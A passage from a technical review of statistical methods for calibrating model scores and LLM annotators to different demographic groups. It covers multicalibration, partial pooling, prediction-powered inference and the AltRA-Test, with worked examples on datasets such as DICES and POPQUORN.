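A rule that sees only the score must treat all texts with the same score alike. In the earlier example with 100 comments, group B objected to one half far more than to the other, but the model gave them all 0.5. That is already the best single score for B, so recalibration leaves the error at 34 points on every comment. More generally, if b(x) is B's rate for text x, f(x) the model's score and r any recalibration rule, then

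$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(b(x)-r(f(x)))^2\bigr] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathrm{Var}(b(x)\mid f(x))\bigr]$$

The right-hand side is the variance of B's rates among texts with the same score. Collecting more labels doesn't reduce it.

Correcting a model's scores doesn't change how it ranks texts if higher scores always stay higher. *PEBS* (Raj, 2026) proves this for corrections that give each annotator their own positive slope and offset, and tests them on PRISM, a dataset in which people rated chatbot answers from 0 to 100. Across 1,394 people, the typical (root mean square) error was 25.5 points with one correction for everyone and 23.3 with individual corrections. The model ranked the same share of answer pairs correctly with either, 0.683. Most of the improvement in error remained when the model's scores were shuffled, so it came from learning how generous each person was on average.

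*Right Order, Wrong Scale* (Lyu and Thompson, 2026) found the same limit with 33 configurations of LLM judges. US workers had rated AI answers to tasks from occupations they had experience in, using a nine-point scale where 7 means usable without edits. The workers rated 61.1% of the answers in the test set as usable, while the judges rated anywhere from 3.0% to 97.9% as usable. Isotonic regression cut the average error to 0.003 points or less for every judge that had scored nearly all the answers. But the corrected scores explained at most 8.5% of the variance in the workers' ratings, and a constant estimate made without the judge's scores was about as accurate for the share of usable answers. Each answer had only one rating, so some of the unexplained variance must be disagreement between workers, which no judge could predict. The study didn't compare demographic groups.

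The correction also has to target the quantity being reported. When Lyu and Thompson corrected the judges' mean ratings and then counted the answers at 7 or above, their estimate of the share of usable answers was typically off by 10.7 percentage points. Corrected means cluster near the overall average, so too few reach 7. Directly calibrating the probability of a rating of at least 7 cut the error to 0.1 percentage points or less.

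### The multicalibration algorithm

Fitting a separate rule for each group is simple when every annotator belongs to one group. When groups overlap, a Black woman's judgement is subject to both the rule for Black annotators and the rule for women, which may conflict. The multicalibration algorithm deals with this by making one correction at a time. In the version that Fedorova and colleagues describe, it works as follows:

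1. For every group on the list and every score v, compute the share u of that group's judgements that are "yes".
2. Find the combination with the largest error, measured as its share of all judgements times $(v-u)^2$.
3. Change the score from v to u for those judgements only.
4. Repeat until the remaining error in every group is below a chosen tolerance.

Each change lowers the model's squared error by exactly the amount computed in step 2, so the algorithm can't go round in circles.

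Suppose a model scores a set of comments at 0.40 for everyone, and the list contains Black annotators, women and men.

| | Share of judgements | Saying "offensive" | Start | After 1 change | After 2 changes | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 10% | 70% | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Black men | 10% | 50% | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Other women | 40% | 45% | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
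| Other men | 40% | 30% | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Black annotators' overall rate is 60%, so their error is 0.20 × 0.20² = 0.008, compared with 0.005 for women and 0.002 for men. The algorithm therefore raises Black annotators' score to 0.60. Among the judgements still at 0.40, men now have the largest error and a rate of 30%, so the algorithm lowers their score to 0.30. Three smaller changes complete the correction.

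Here the algorithm finds the right rate for Black women even though they aren't on the list, but it won't always do so. If the four rates were 60%, 20%, 35% and 45%, then Black annotators, women and men would each have an overall rate of 40%. The algorithm would stop at once, leaving the score 20 points too low for Black women and 20 points too high for Black men. To find this error, someone would have to add Black women to the list. Large errors in small groups can also remain, because this version, like the earlier definitions, weights each group's error by its size before comparing it with the tolerance.

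The list can include sets of judgements defined by both annotator and text, such as group B's judgements of comments about religion. The algorithm can then correct differences that the original score doesn't reflect, provided that someone has identified the right feature of the texts and collected labels for it. Fedorova and colleagues prove that extra groups can lower the squared error only if they provide new information about the model's mistakes. When they predicted whether a model's answers were correct, adding groups based on the model's written reasoning to groups based on topic cut the squared error by 4.5% to 15.0% on four benchmarks. None of their groups consisted of annotators, so this is only indirect evidence that the algorithm would work for groups of annotators.

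### Fitting to votes or to majority labels

Fitting any of these corrections to majority labels pushes scores towards 0 or 1 and away from the share of people who object, just as training on majority labels does.

*Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (Tao, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports a small simulation in which temperature scaling fitted to majority labels cut the calibration error against those labels from 0.033 to 0.011, but raised the error against individual annotators' labels from 0.063 to 0.096. The paper also tests several corrections on ChaosNLI, the dataset of sentence pairs with 100 votes each. The table gives the expected calibration error of a RoBERTa classifier, measured against labels drawn at random from people's votes.

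| Correction | Calibration error |
|---|---|
| None | 0.278 |
| Temperature scaling, majority labels | 0.106 |
| Temperature scaling, all votes | 0.032 |
| Temperature scaling, one random vote per text | 0.028 |
| Isotonic regression, all votes | 0.027 |

More flexible corrections fitted to majority labels did no better than ordinary temperature scaling, so the labels were the main problem.

One vote per text was enough because log loss on single labels rewards predicting the full label distribution, and the noise in single votes averages out over many texts. This helps with small groups, since a correction for group B may need only one label from B on each of several hundred texts. Tao and colleagues didn't test groups of annotators, though. The labels would also have to come from many members of the group, because a correction based on labels from only five people would fit those five rather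 than the whole group.

Tao and colleagues also tried softening the majority labels by an amount based on the model's average confidence. This cut the error to 0.042 without using any individual votes. The method corrects general overconfidence, but it can't show how one group differs from another.

A related proposal changes the measure of calibration. Leznik (2026), in *Soft Mean Expected Calibration Error (SMECE)*, replaces the share of correct or positive labels in each bin with the average of labels that are themselves probabilities, such as the share of annotators who said "offensive". If $\bar p_b$ is the model's average probability in bin b, $\bar y_b$ the average vote share and $n_b$ the number of texts out of n, then

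$$\mathrm{SMECE} = \sum_{b}\frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\bar p_b-\bar y_b\bigr|$$

In simulations, a model that gave exactly the right probabilities had a SMECE of zero, but its ordinary ECE against labels rounded to yes or no stayed at about 0.115 no matter how large the sample was.

Ordinary ECE is the wrong measure for labels that are probabilities if one rounds them, but not if one keeps every annotator's answer as a separate label. Leznik's conclusion that it is wrong for all such labels is therefore too broad. If each text has the same number of answers, the average vote share in a bin equals the share of "offensive" answers in it, so ordinary ECE on the separate answers is identical to the measure that uses vote shares. Both measures average over bins, so neither would reveal the errors for group B in the example with 100 comments.

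### Partial pooling

A correction fitted only to a small group's labels is noisy, and one fitted to everyone's labels ignores the group. Partial pooling takes a weighted average of the two. Let $\hat\theta_g$ be the correction estimated from group g alone, $V_g$ the variance of its sampling error, $\hat\theta$ the overall correction and τ² the variance of the true corrections across groups. The combined estimate is

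$$\hat\theta_g^{\text{pooled}} = \omega_g\,\hat\theta_g + (1-\omega_g)\,\hat\theta, \qquad \omega_g = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+V_g}$$

Suppose a model's scores are 4 points too low for annotators overall, and the true corrections for different groups have a standard deviation of 5 points. Compared with one group's labels, the scores are on average 16 points too low, with a standard error of 10 points. The weight on the group's own estimate is 25 ÷ (25 + 100) = 0.2, so the correction is 0.2 × 16 + 0.8 × 4 = 6.4 points. With ten times as many labels, the weight would be 0.71 and the correction 12.6 points.

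Partial pooling lowers the average error across groups, because extreme estimates from small samples are usually partly due to chance. But if this group's scores really are 16 points too low, the pooled correction removes less than half of the error. Partial pooling therefore works against per-group calibration when a group is both small and truly unusual.

Raj used this formula to fit corrections for individual people in PRISM. Fitting each person's correction separately gave a typical error of 23.7 points, and pooling reduced it to 23.3. Raj also tested whether six characteristics, such as age, education and political orientation, explained the offsets and slopes. Only gender's effect on the offsets remained significant after adjusting for multiple tests, and it explained 1.8% of their variance. Grouping people by these characteristics therefore can't replace individual corrections, though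 small effects on individuals can still matter for a group's average.

Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, applied partial pooling to the human ratings themselves. They analysed 1,340 conversations from DICES (the 990 and the 350 together) with 252 annotators. In the simplest of their models with demographics, the tendency of annotator i to rate conversation j unsafe is

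$$\alpha + u_i + c_j + \beta_{\text{race}} + \beta_{\text{gender}} + \beta_{\text{age}} + \beta_{\text{education}} + \beta_{\text{phase}}$$

Here $u_i$ is the annotator's strictness, $c_j$ describes the conversation, and the phase is the round of data collection. The model pulls each annotator's strictness towards a common average, and does the same for conversations. Hundreds of ratings from one very strict person therefore can't count as independent, whereas they could in the regressions of Pei and Jurgens.

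The model gives each demographic group its own coefficient instead of pooling the groups in this way. It places only a weak assumption on each coefficient, that it isn't very large, so estimates for small groups stay uncertain. The data include ten Indigenous annotators. Among annotators without education beyond high school, Homan and colleagues estimate that the odds of an "unsafe" rating are 3.12 times as high for Indigenous as for white annotators, but the 95% interval runs from 0.79 to 15.71 and so includes 1, which would mean no difference.

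Homan and colleagues report that race matters mainly in combination with other characteristics. For example, they estimate that East Asian women are about half as likely as white men to rate a conversation unsafe. But the data include only 24 East Asian annotators of any gender, and models that included such combinations predicted ratings about as well as models that didn't.

These models also describe general tendencies, not reactions to particular texts. In one conversation, a user said they were off to look for the lynching tree, and the chatbot cheerfully replied that it would be there when they returned. Among the 23 Black annotators, 70% rated this reply unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 white annotators. The true gap may be smaller, because the difference has a standard error of about 14 points and Homan and colleagues chose the conversation as an illustration. To estimate the gap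 for a particular conversation, a model would need an effect of race that varies by conversation. Homan and colleagues explain how to add one, but none of their reported models includes it.

### Correcting a group's average

To estimate a group's average over a collection, one doesn't need to know which texts the model gets wrong, only how large its error is on average. Suppose the model has scored all N texts, and a random sample of n texts also has labels from members of the group. If $f_i$ is the model's score for text i and $h_j$ is a human label for text j in the sample, the prediction-powered estimate of the group's average is

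$$\hat\theta = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i}_{\text{model's average}} \;+\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(h_j-f_j)}_{\text{average correction}}$$

The group's true average equals the model's average plus the average difference between the group's labels and the model's scores. Scoring every text with the model gives the model's average exactly, so only the average difference has to be estimated from the sample of texts the group labelled. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) shows that confidence intervals built this way are valid without any assumptions about the model, though a bad model makes them wider.

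Suppose a model gives 10,000 comments an average score of 0.30. A hundred randomly chosen comments each get a label from a different, randomly chosen member of group B, and 48 of these labels are "offensive". The model's average score on the same 100 comments is 0.33, so the correction is 0.48 − 0.33 = 0.15 and the estimate is 0.30 + 0.15 = 0.45. The estimate is lower than the 0.48 from the labels alone because the model's average score is higher on the sample than on the whole collection, which suggests that the sample happened to contain slightly more offensive comments.

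The estimate's standard error depends on how much the differences between labels and scores vary. Suppose that B's true rates vary across comments with a standard deviation of 27 points, and that the model predicts each one exactly 15 points too low. The standard error is then 4.2 points, compared with 5.0 for the labels alone. Matching that precision without the model would take 142 labels instead of 100. The gain is limited because members of B disagree with each other about the same comment, and no model of the group's rate can predict that disagreement. On subjective tasks, most of the estimate's precision therefore comes from the human labels.

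Real models help less. With the best possible weight on the model's scores in the formula, the standard error is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-R^2}$, where R² is the share of the variance in human labels that the scores explain. For the judges that Lyu and Thompson tested, R² was at most 0.085, so the standard error could fall by at most 4.3%. In their experiments, the change ranged from a 4% reduction to a 2% increase. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) likewise finds that a corrected judge improves on human labels alone only for some combinations of the judge's accuracy and the true rate.

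For a small group, the main difficulty is getting enough labels. If B makes up 5% of annotators, a random sample of 200 labels contains about ten from B, and even with the nearly perfect model above, the standard error would be 13 points. One remedy is to combine prediction-powered estimates with partial pooling. *Prediction-Powered Adaptive Shrinkage Estimation* (Li and Ignatiadis, 2025) does this for many averages at once. But *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* (2026) warns that pooling the estimates can make any single estimate's confidence interval invalid. Its method shares information across tasks only to recalibrate the model, then corrects each task's estimate with that task's own labels. For annotators, this would mean recalibrating with everyone's labels and estimating the final correction from the group's own.

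### Perspective-Driven Inference

Another remedy is to collect more labels where the model does worst. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks*, by Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić, introduces a method for this called Perspective-Driven Inference. It estimates a separate average for each demographic group from a fixed budget of human labels.

The method treats each possible pairing of a text with an annotator as something it could pay to label. It spends half of the budget, 100 of 200 labels, on randomly chosen pairs. A standard machine-learning model (a set of decision trees) then learns to predict the LLM's squared error from the annotator's demographics alone. The method spends the rest of the budget in three batches, updating the predictions after each one. The probability of labelling pair i, with an annotator whose demographic profile is $d_i$, is proportional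 to the predicted error:

$$\pi_i \propto \widehat{\mathrm{err}}(d_i)$$

A small uniform component keeps every probability above zero.

Choosing pairs this way would distort the averages, so the method weights each label by $1/\pi_i$, where $\pi_i$ is the pair's chance of being sampled. If women over 50 have a 30% chance of being sampled and men over 50 a 15% chance, each man's label counts twice as much as each woman's. The method then uses these weights to compute a prediction-powered estimate for each group.

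Mehrotra and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 ratings from each of two POPQUORN tasks, with GPT-5.2 as the main model. They compared it with ordinary prediction-powered estimates from 200 labels chosen uniformly at random. The table shows the average error over 20 trials, in percentage points. The rows for the model alone use a prompt with ten example ratings. Of the three prompts tested, this one had the lowest average error on offensiveness and nearly the same error as the others on politeness.

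| | All age groups | 18–34 | 35–49 | 50 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness, model alone | 14.21 | 8.01 | 10.06 | 24.54 |
| Offensiveness, uniform sampling | 3.86 | 2.38 | 3.57 | 5.64 |
| Offensiveness, Perspective-Driven Inference | 6.04 | 7.31 | 5.57 | 5.24 |
| Politeness, model alone | 7.52 | 2.45 | 3.81 | 16.31 |
| Politeness, uniform sampling | 6.35 | 2.93 | 2.49 | 13.63 |
| Politeness, Perspective-Driven Inference | 7.10 | 5.51 | 4.58 | 11.23 |

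Human labels greatly reduced the error on offensiveness for annotators aged 50 and over. Uniform sampling collected about 22 labels from this group and cut the error from more than 24 points to 5.64. Perspective-Driven Inference collected about 26 and cut it to 5.24. Human labels helped much less on politeness, where the error for the oldest group was 11.46 points with a plain prompt without examples and 11.23 with Perspective-Driven Inference.

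Results from the other seven models, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, show why correction is necessary. Without it, the 95% confidence intervals contained the true group averages at most 73% of the time for any combination of the eight models and three prompts, with a median of 45% for politeness and 9% for offensiveness. The intervals were narrow because the models scored every text, but they were centred on the wrong values. The ten example ratings alone sometimes removed much of the error, cutting Claude Haiku 4.5's error on offensiveness from 28.9 to 5.3 points. Newer versions have since replaced several of these models.

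### The cost of adaptive sampling

Mehrotra and colleagues present their method as a way to improve estimates for the hardest groups while making the average over all groups somewhat worse. Their results clearly show the worsening, but the improvement could be due to chance. If the errors in the 20 trials are roughly normal, the difference between 5.24 and 5.64 points has a standard error of more than 1 point. The larger improvement on politeness, from 13.63 to 11.23, is also within the range of chance. By contrast, the increase in error from 2.38 to 7.31 for the youngest group on offensiveness is nearly four standard errors.

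The weights are a more likely cause of the youngest group's larger error than the number of labels, which averaged 85 under Perspective-Driven Inference and 87 under uniform sampling. When some labels count far more than others, the average depends heavily on a few people. For example, if 50 labels have a weight of 1 and ten have a weight of 10, the 60 labels are about as informative as 21 with equal weights.

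The sampling rule also treats a large error the same way whether the model predicts a group's average poorly or the group's members disagree with each other. As Mehrotra and colleagues acknowledge, it will allocate extra labels to a divided group even if the model already predicts that group's average well.

Adaptive sampling can help only if the model's error differs between groups. Mehrotra and colleagues tested for such differences on three more datasets, covering irony, sarcasm and hate speech, and found none that were statistically significant after correcting for multiple tests. They ran adaptive sampling only on the sarcasm data, where the difference was largest. It collected 38% more labels from Black annotators than uniform sampling did, and the error for them fell from 8.67 points to 8.21, but the average error over all ethnic groups rose from 8.59 to 9.51. They recommend using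 the first, random batch of labels to check whether the error differs between groups before choosing a method.

When the groups that matter are known in advance, a simpler option is to give each group a fixed quota of labels and weight all labels within a group equally. The paper doesn't test this. Under Perspective-Driven Inference, the number of labels a group gets still depends on its size, so a small group with somewhat larger errors gets only a few more. Splitting 200 labels equally among the three age groups would give each about 67. On the offensiveness task, that would cut the standard error for annotators aged 50 and over by about 43% compared with uniform sampling, and raise it by about 17% for those aged 35 to 49.

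## How can one test whether a model represents every group?

Researchers can use each group's labels to test whether a model needs correcting, as well as to correct it. Comparing the model with each group separately is a better test than comparing it with all annotators pooled, which a model can easily pass by following only the largest group. But most datasets have too few annotators per group for a firm answer about whether the model represents each one.

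### A test for replacing one annotator

Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *ALTRA-TEST*, introduced a test of whether an LLM can take the place of one human annotator. AltRA-Test needs at least three human labels per text but doesn't need to know who gave them. It works as follows:

1. Draw texts at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original set.
2. For each text, draw three of its human labels. These form the human panel.
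3. Replace one of the three, chosen at random, with the model's label. This gives the mixed panel.
4. Over all the texts, compute Krippendorff's alpha for the human panels ($R_h$) and for the mixed panels ($R_m$).
5. Add a margin of 10% of the human disagreement to the change in agreement:

$$\Delta_{\text{adj}} = (R_m - R_h) + 0.1\,(1-R_h)$$

6. Repeat this several hundred times. The model passes if the result is above zero in at least 95% of the repetitions.

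On DICES-350, agreement among people is 0.20, so their disagreement is 0.80 and the margin, which is 10% of that disagreement, is 0.08. The mixed panels' agreement must therefore exceed 0.12 by enough to allow for sampling error. Omar and colleagues chose the 10% using simulations in which each text had a correct label. With 200 texts, 98% of the simulated models that were less noisy than the simulated people passed the test, and fewer than 5% of the noisier models did.

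A panel of three contains three pairs of labels, and the model's label is in two of them. If the model uses each label as often as people do, and A is its agreement with a single annotator, then

$$R_m = \frac{R_h + 2A}{3}, \qquad \text{so the model can pass only if} \quad A > R_h - 0.15\,(1-R_h)$$

When human agreement is 0.20, A only has to be above 0.08. When human agreement is below 0.13, even random labels (A = 0) fall within the margin. In the simulations, random labels began to pass once human agreement was below 0.1, and Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only where human agreement is at least 0.2.

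### Passing by following the larger group

Suppose each text has labels from nine members of group A and one member of group B. Members of A agree with one another at 0.5, and A and B agree only at chance level. Since 80% of annotator pairs are within A, overall human agreement is 0.40 and the margin is 0.06. The table compares two models, each as noisy as a member of the group it follows.

| | Agreement with one annotator | Agreement of the mixed panels | Change |
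|---|---|---|---|
| Model that follows A | 0.45 | 0.43 | +0.03 |
| Model that follows B | 0.05 | 0.17 | −0.23 |

Replacing an annotator with the model that ignores group B raises agreement, because the replaced annotator is sometimes from B. The model that represents B faithfully fails the test by a wide margin.

Omar and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with ten annotators split into two groups, with ratios ranging from nine to one to five to five. Models that followed the larger group often passed, sometimes even when they were noisier than people, while models that followed the smaller group rarely passed when the larger group was much larger, even when they were less noisy than people. The difference disappeared as the groups approached equal size.

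The test should behave this way if the goal is to keep the judgement that most annotators share. To test whether a model represents each group, Omar and colleagues recommend drawing the panels from one group at a time.

### Thirteen groups in DICES-350

They did this for 13 groups in DICES-350, defined by age, education, gender or race. Four of the 11 models passed against the whole pool: GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.1 Pro and the open model Gemma-3-12B. Only Gemma-3-12B also passed in all 13 groups. The other three failed in the Latinx group, and GPT-5.6 Luna failed in two other groups as well.

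Omar and colleagues conclude that testing by group exposed a misalignment that the pooled test had averaged out. They may be right, but the requirement differed between groups. The last column of the table applies the formula above to the agreement they report for each racial group.

| | Annotators | Agreement within the group | Agreement the model needs with one member |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 30 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
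| Asian | 26 | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| Multiracial | 16 | 0.18 | 0.06 |
| Black | 29 | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| Latinx | 22 | 0.25 | 0.14 |

Latinx annotators agreed with one another more than any other group did, so their test was the hardest to pass. A model whose agreement with every annotator was 0.10 would meet the requirement for white annotators but not for Latinx annotators, although it fitted both groups equally well. White annotators agreed with one another so little that a model could meet their requirement with labels barely better than random. In eight of the 13 groups, agreement was below the recommended minimum of 0.2.

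Careless annotators may account for part of this difference. Omar and colleagues used all 123 original annotators, including the 19 whom Aroyo and colleagues had dropped for poor work. The group sizes before and after the removal suggest that none of the 19 was Latinx. Careless labels would have lowered agreement in the other groups and made their tests easier.

There are three more reasons not to treat a failure as proof of misalignment:

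- The model has to show that any loss of agreement is within the margin, so it fails whenever the evidence is unclear. All the failures here were narrow, with results only slightly below zero.
- The test resamples texts and labels but not people. Another 22 Latinx annotators might have turned these failures into passes. They might equally have turned passes into failures, and one of the education groups had only seven members.
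- Thirteen tests give a model 13 chances to fail. A model with a 95% chance of passing each one would pass all of them only 51% of the time if the results were independent. Each annotator belongs to four of the groups, so the results are related and the real figure would be higher.

Agreement is also a poor measure of differences between groups. In DICES, POPQUORN and D3CODE, Wang and colleagues found that pairs of annotators from the same group agreed about as often as pairs from different groups, with a gap of at most 3.1 percentage points. Overall, pairs agreed 63% to 71% of the time. A panel from one group therefore looks much like a panel from the whole pool, and a model can fail to capture what sets the group apart yet agree with it almost as often.

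### The equivalence version

The ordinary test never fails a model for raising agreement, so it also accepts models whose labels are more uniform than people's. Suppose each person gives a text's most typical label half the time and otherwise picks a label at random, in proportion to how common each label is. Agreement between two people is then 0.25. A model that always gives the typical label has an agreement of 0.50 with each person, and adding it raises the panels' agreement from 0.25 to 0.42. The model passes easily, but someone who saw only its labels would think that people hardly disagree.

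For researchers who want to preserve this variation, Omar and colleagues propose an equivalence version, in which agreement must neither rise nor fall by more than the margin. The model in the example would fail, because its rise of 0.17 is more than twice the margin of 0.075. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) used an earlier equivalence test and found an LLM statistically indistinguishable from human annotators on a set of film ratings, but could not establish this on a set of fact-checking labels.

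Establishing equivalence takes much more data. In simulations with a slightly wider margin of 12.5%, models exactly as noisy as people passed only 7% of the time with 100 texts, 36% with 200 and 52% with 300. A model may therefore fail only because there were too few texts.

Omar and colleagues suggest the equivalence version for datasets that don't record annotators' groups, but it can't reveal a neglected group. In the example with nine members of A and one of B, the model that ignored B raised agreement by 0.03, which is within the margin. Both versions also take only one label per text from the model, so neither tests whether the model's probabilities are calibrated.

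### How many annotators a group needs

To test calibration directly, one can compare the model's probability for a text with the share of the group that chose the label. If the group's true rate is p and n of its members rated the text, the standard error of the observed share is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At a rate of 50%, the standard error is 25 points with four annotators and about 7 points with 50. The table also gives the standard error of the difference between two groups of that size, and the root mean square error one would observe for a model that is really 10 points off. For a perfect model, this error equals the standard error in the first column of results.

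| Annotators from the group | Standard error of the rate (points) | Standard error of a difference between two groups | Observed error of a model 10 points off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 71 | 51 |
| 4 | 25 | 35 | 27 |
| 10 | 16 | 22 | 19 |
| 50 | 7 | 10 | 12 |

With four annotators per group, a perfect model appears to be off by 25 points, and a model with a real error of 10 points appears to be off by 27. Even with 50 annotators from each of two groups, a difference between them on a single text has to be about 20 points before it can be clearly distinguished from chance.

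Most datasets are far from these numbers, because researchers usually collect only three to five labels per text. If a group makes up 15% of annotators, 44% of texts with five randomly assigned annotators will have no label from that group.

Such datasets can't test a model on a small group's view of a single text, but they can still show how far off it is on average over many texts, because one can estimate the noise and subtract it. If f is the model's probability and $\hat p$ the observed share among n annotators, an unbiased estimate of the squared error on one text is

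$$(f-\hat p)^2 - \frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n-1}$$

The estimate for a single text is very noisy and can be negative, but the average over hundreds of texts is useful. The method requires at least two annotators from the group for each text. It also assumes that different texts have different annotators, because otherwise the annotators' personal strictness doesn't average out.

Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, measured the effect of ignoring that the same annotators rate many texts. They simulated a model that labels texts as well as the human pool and a worse one with 30% of its labels altered at random, then tested how reliably they could tell the two apart. On DICES-350, with 5,000 ratings, a comparison of accuracy gave a p-value of 0.019 when they drew new annotators for each text and 0.045 when they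 kept the same annotators across texts, as in the real data. For a measure that compares whole distributions, keeping the same annotators raised the most efficient panel size from 40 annotators per text to 100.

Other simulations also favour large panels. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that even with 1,000 texts, it took at least 25 annotators per text to distinguish two models by their average error. Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2026), in *Forest vs Tree*, are more optimistic about the total number of ratings needed. For every dataset they tested, 1,000 ratings or fewer were enough on at least one measure, but almost always with more than ten annotators per text. These figures are for comparisons with the whole pool, so a study of several groups would presumably need similar numbers from each group.

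### How pooled labels flatter a model

A low score for a group can simply mean that its members disagree with each other, so one needs to know how well a person would score. The usual comparison, used in earlier studies, makes the model look too good because it compares the model with the median of all the human ratings but compares people only with one another. He, Shan and colleagues (2026) examined this comparison in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, using three sets of ratings from software engineering, including ratings of how readable pieces of code are and how well a programmer's note explains the reason for a change.

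| | Model and the pooled rating | People with one another | One person and the others' pooled rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readability, 124 pieces of code | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.40 |
| Explaining the reason, all 400 notes | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Explaining the reason, the 200 most disputed notes | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.57 |

On readability, Mistral Large scored 0.28 against the pooled ratings, while people scored 0.23 against one another. This comparison favoured the model, because pooling removes much of the noise from the ratings. When He and colleagues compared each of the nine raters with the median of the other eight, people scored 0.40, which was higher than the model's 0.28, though the difference was not statistically significant. The formula for averages used earlier for GPT-4 on DICES-350 also predicts 0.40 for people who agree with one another at 0.23.

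On the disputed notes, the same change cut GPT-4's lead from 0.24 to 0.06, which was no longer significant. Selecting items on which two people disagree also lowers their agreement with each other, so any human or model whose scores weren't used in the selection looks better by comparison. On summaries of code that all three raters had scored differently, GPT-4-turbo led by 0.43 even with the fairer baseline. He and colleagues then put one of the human raters in the model's place and used the other two to decide which summaries were disputed. The human "judge" led by 0.48 on summaries of Java code and 0.39 on Python, while GPT-4-turbo led by only 0.26 and 0.30 on the same summaries.

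Three newer models, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, all since superseded, did not consistently improve on the older ones. On readability, their agreement with the pooled rating was only 0.17 to 0.19.

None of these raters were demographic groups, but one could make the same mistake within a group by comparing the model with the group's average and members only with each other. He and colleagues also propose a single score, Human-Ceiling Agreement, which would be a poor choice for comparing groups because it gives more weight to items on which raters agree. In their worked example, an item rated 5, 5 and 5 has a weight of 2, and one rated 1, 3 and 5 has a weight of zero. A text on which two groups disagree sharply would therefore count for little or nothing.

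### A baseline for differences between groups

Predictions of how groups differ need their own baseline, because differences are much noisier than averages. Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, had GPT-4.1 answer 22 new questions as simulated residents of the Baltimore area, and registered its predictions before the real survey. They then split the 1,161 real respondents into random halves to see how well the two halves' results matched. The table gives rank correlations across the questions.

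| | One half of respondents and the other | GPT-4.1 and all respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer | 0.98 | 0.71 |
| City minus county residents | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Black minus white residents | 0.87 | 0.68 |
| Full-time employed minus unemployed | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Conservatives minus liberals | 0.35 | 0.08 |

The same people give a nearly perfect ranking of the average answers but a poor ranking of the differences between conservatives and liberals. The 0.57 for employment is about as good as the match between two halves of the sample, but it would look mediocre without the first column.

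Bafna and colleagues treat the first column as an upper limit, but each half is a noisy sample. By the standard correction, a perfect prediction of the political differences would correlate with the full sample at about 0.72, so GPT-4.1 had more room to improve than the column's 0.35 suggests. With only 22 questions, though, each correlation has a standard error of about 0.2. The simulated answers also varied less than the real ones (average variance 0.06 versus 0.10), and correlations of averages and differences don't show this.

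### What to report

An evaluation of whether a model represents a set of groups should report:

- The model's error for each group, with the number of people and ratings behind it. Comparisons between groups should use the same number of ratings per text.
- The correlation between predicted and actual group deviations, and the correlation that a second sample of people achieves.
- The distance between the model's label distribution and the group's, for example earth mover's distance, as well as the difference in means.
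- Intervals that come from resampling annotators as well as texts, with an adjustment for the number of groups tested.
- A human baseline in which each member of a group is compared with the rest of that group, in the same way as the model.
- Separate results for disputed texts, and every annotator's individual ratings, so that others can repeat the analysis with different groups.

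## Which groups should a model be calibrated to?

All of these measurements depend on which groups are chosen, and the best choice depends on how the model's output will be used. Demographic groups predict judgements weakly, but they are needed to check whether a model serves some people worse than others. People's values and past ratings predict judgements better, so they suit tools that adapt to a user. If a written rule decides the label, the model should follow it, although the groups' judgements still matter when writing the rule.

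### Demographic groups, shared values and individuals

| | How well it predicts | Data it needs | What people disclose | Risk of stereotyping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic groups | weakly, better when the text concerns the group | many annotators per group, no ratings from a new person | race, age, gender and similar details | high |
| Groups sharing values | better | some ratings or reasons from each new person | values, which may reveal politics or religion | lower, but a guess about someone's values can be wrong |
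| Individuals | best | past ratings from every person | a record of their judgements | lowest |

In the three datasets that Wang and colleagues examined, no single demographic characteristic explained more than 6.2% of the variation in labels for the same text. The maximum was 2.6% in POPQUORN and 1.7% in DICES. Group averages can still differ noticeably. If 42% of one group and 58% of an equally large group applied a label, group membership would explain only 2.6% of the variation.

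The list of groups should also depend on what the texts are about, because demographics matter more for some texts than others. Orlikowski and colleagues cite evidence that a demographic characteristic affects judgements most when the text concerns it, as when LGBTQ annotators judge homophobic comments. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that demographics don't consistently explain disagreement on tasks with less social content, such as judging whether two words are similar.

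A group's general tendency can mislead too. In D3CODE, annotators from Japan were less likely than others to call texts offensive, but one of them objected to a post that most annotators accepted, which was about a historically sensitive subject. Wang and colleagues tested whether models could predict when a group would depart from its usual tendency. With the best prompt, which asked for reasoning about the annotator's background, models predicted the direction of the departure correctly less than 4 percentage points more often than chance.

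Values may be a better basis for groups than demographics. *Beyond Consensus* cites a finding that moral values influence judgements of offensiveness more than geographic or cultural background. In their study of value profiles, Sorensen and colleagues found that two clusters of DICES raters predicted new raters' judgements better than the best demographic grouping, country. The clusters had an advantage, though, because the method used some of each new rater's own ratings to choose their cluster. Combining value profiles with demographics generally gave the best predictions.

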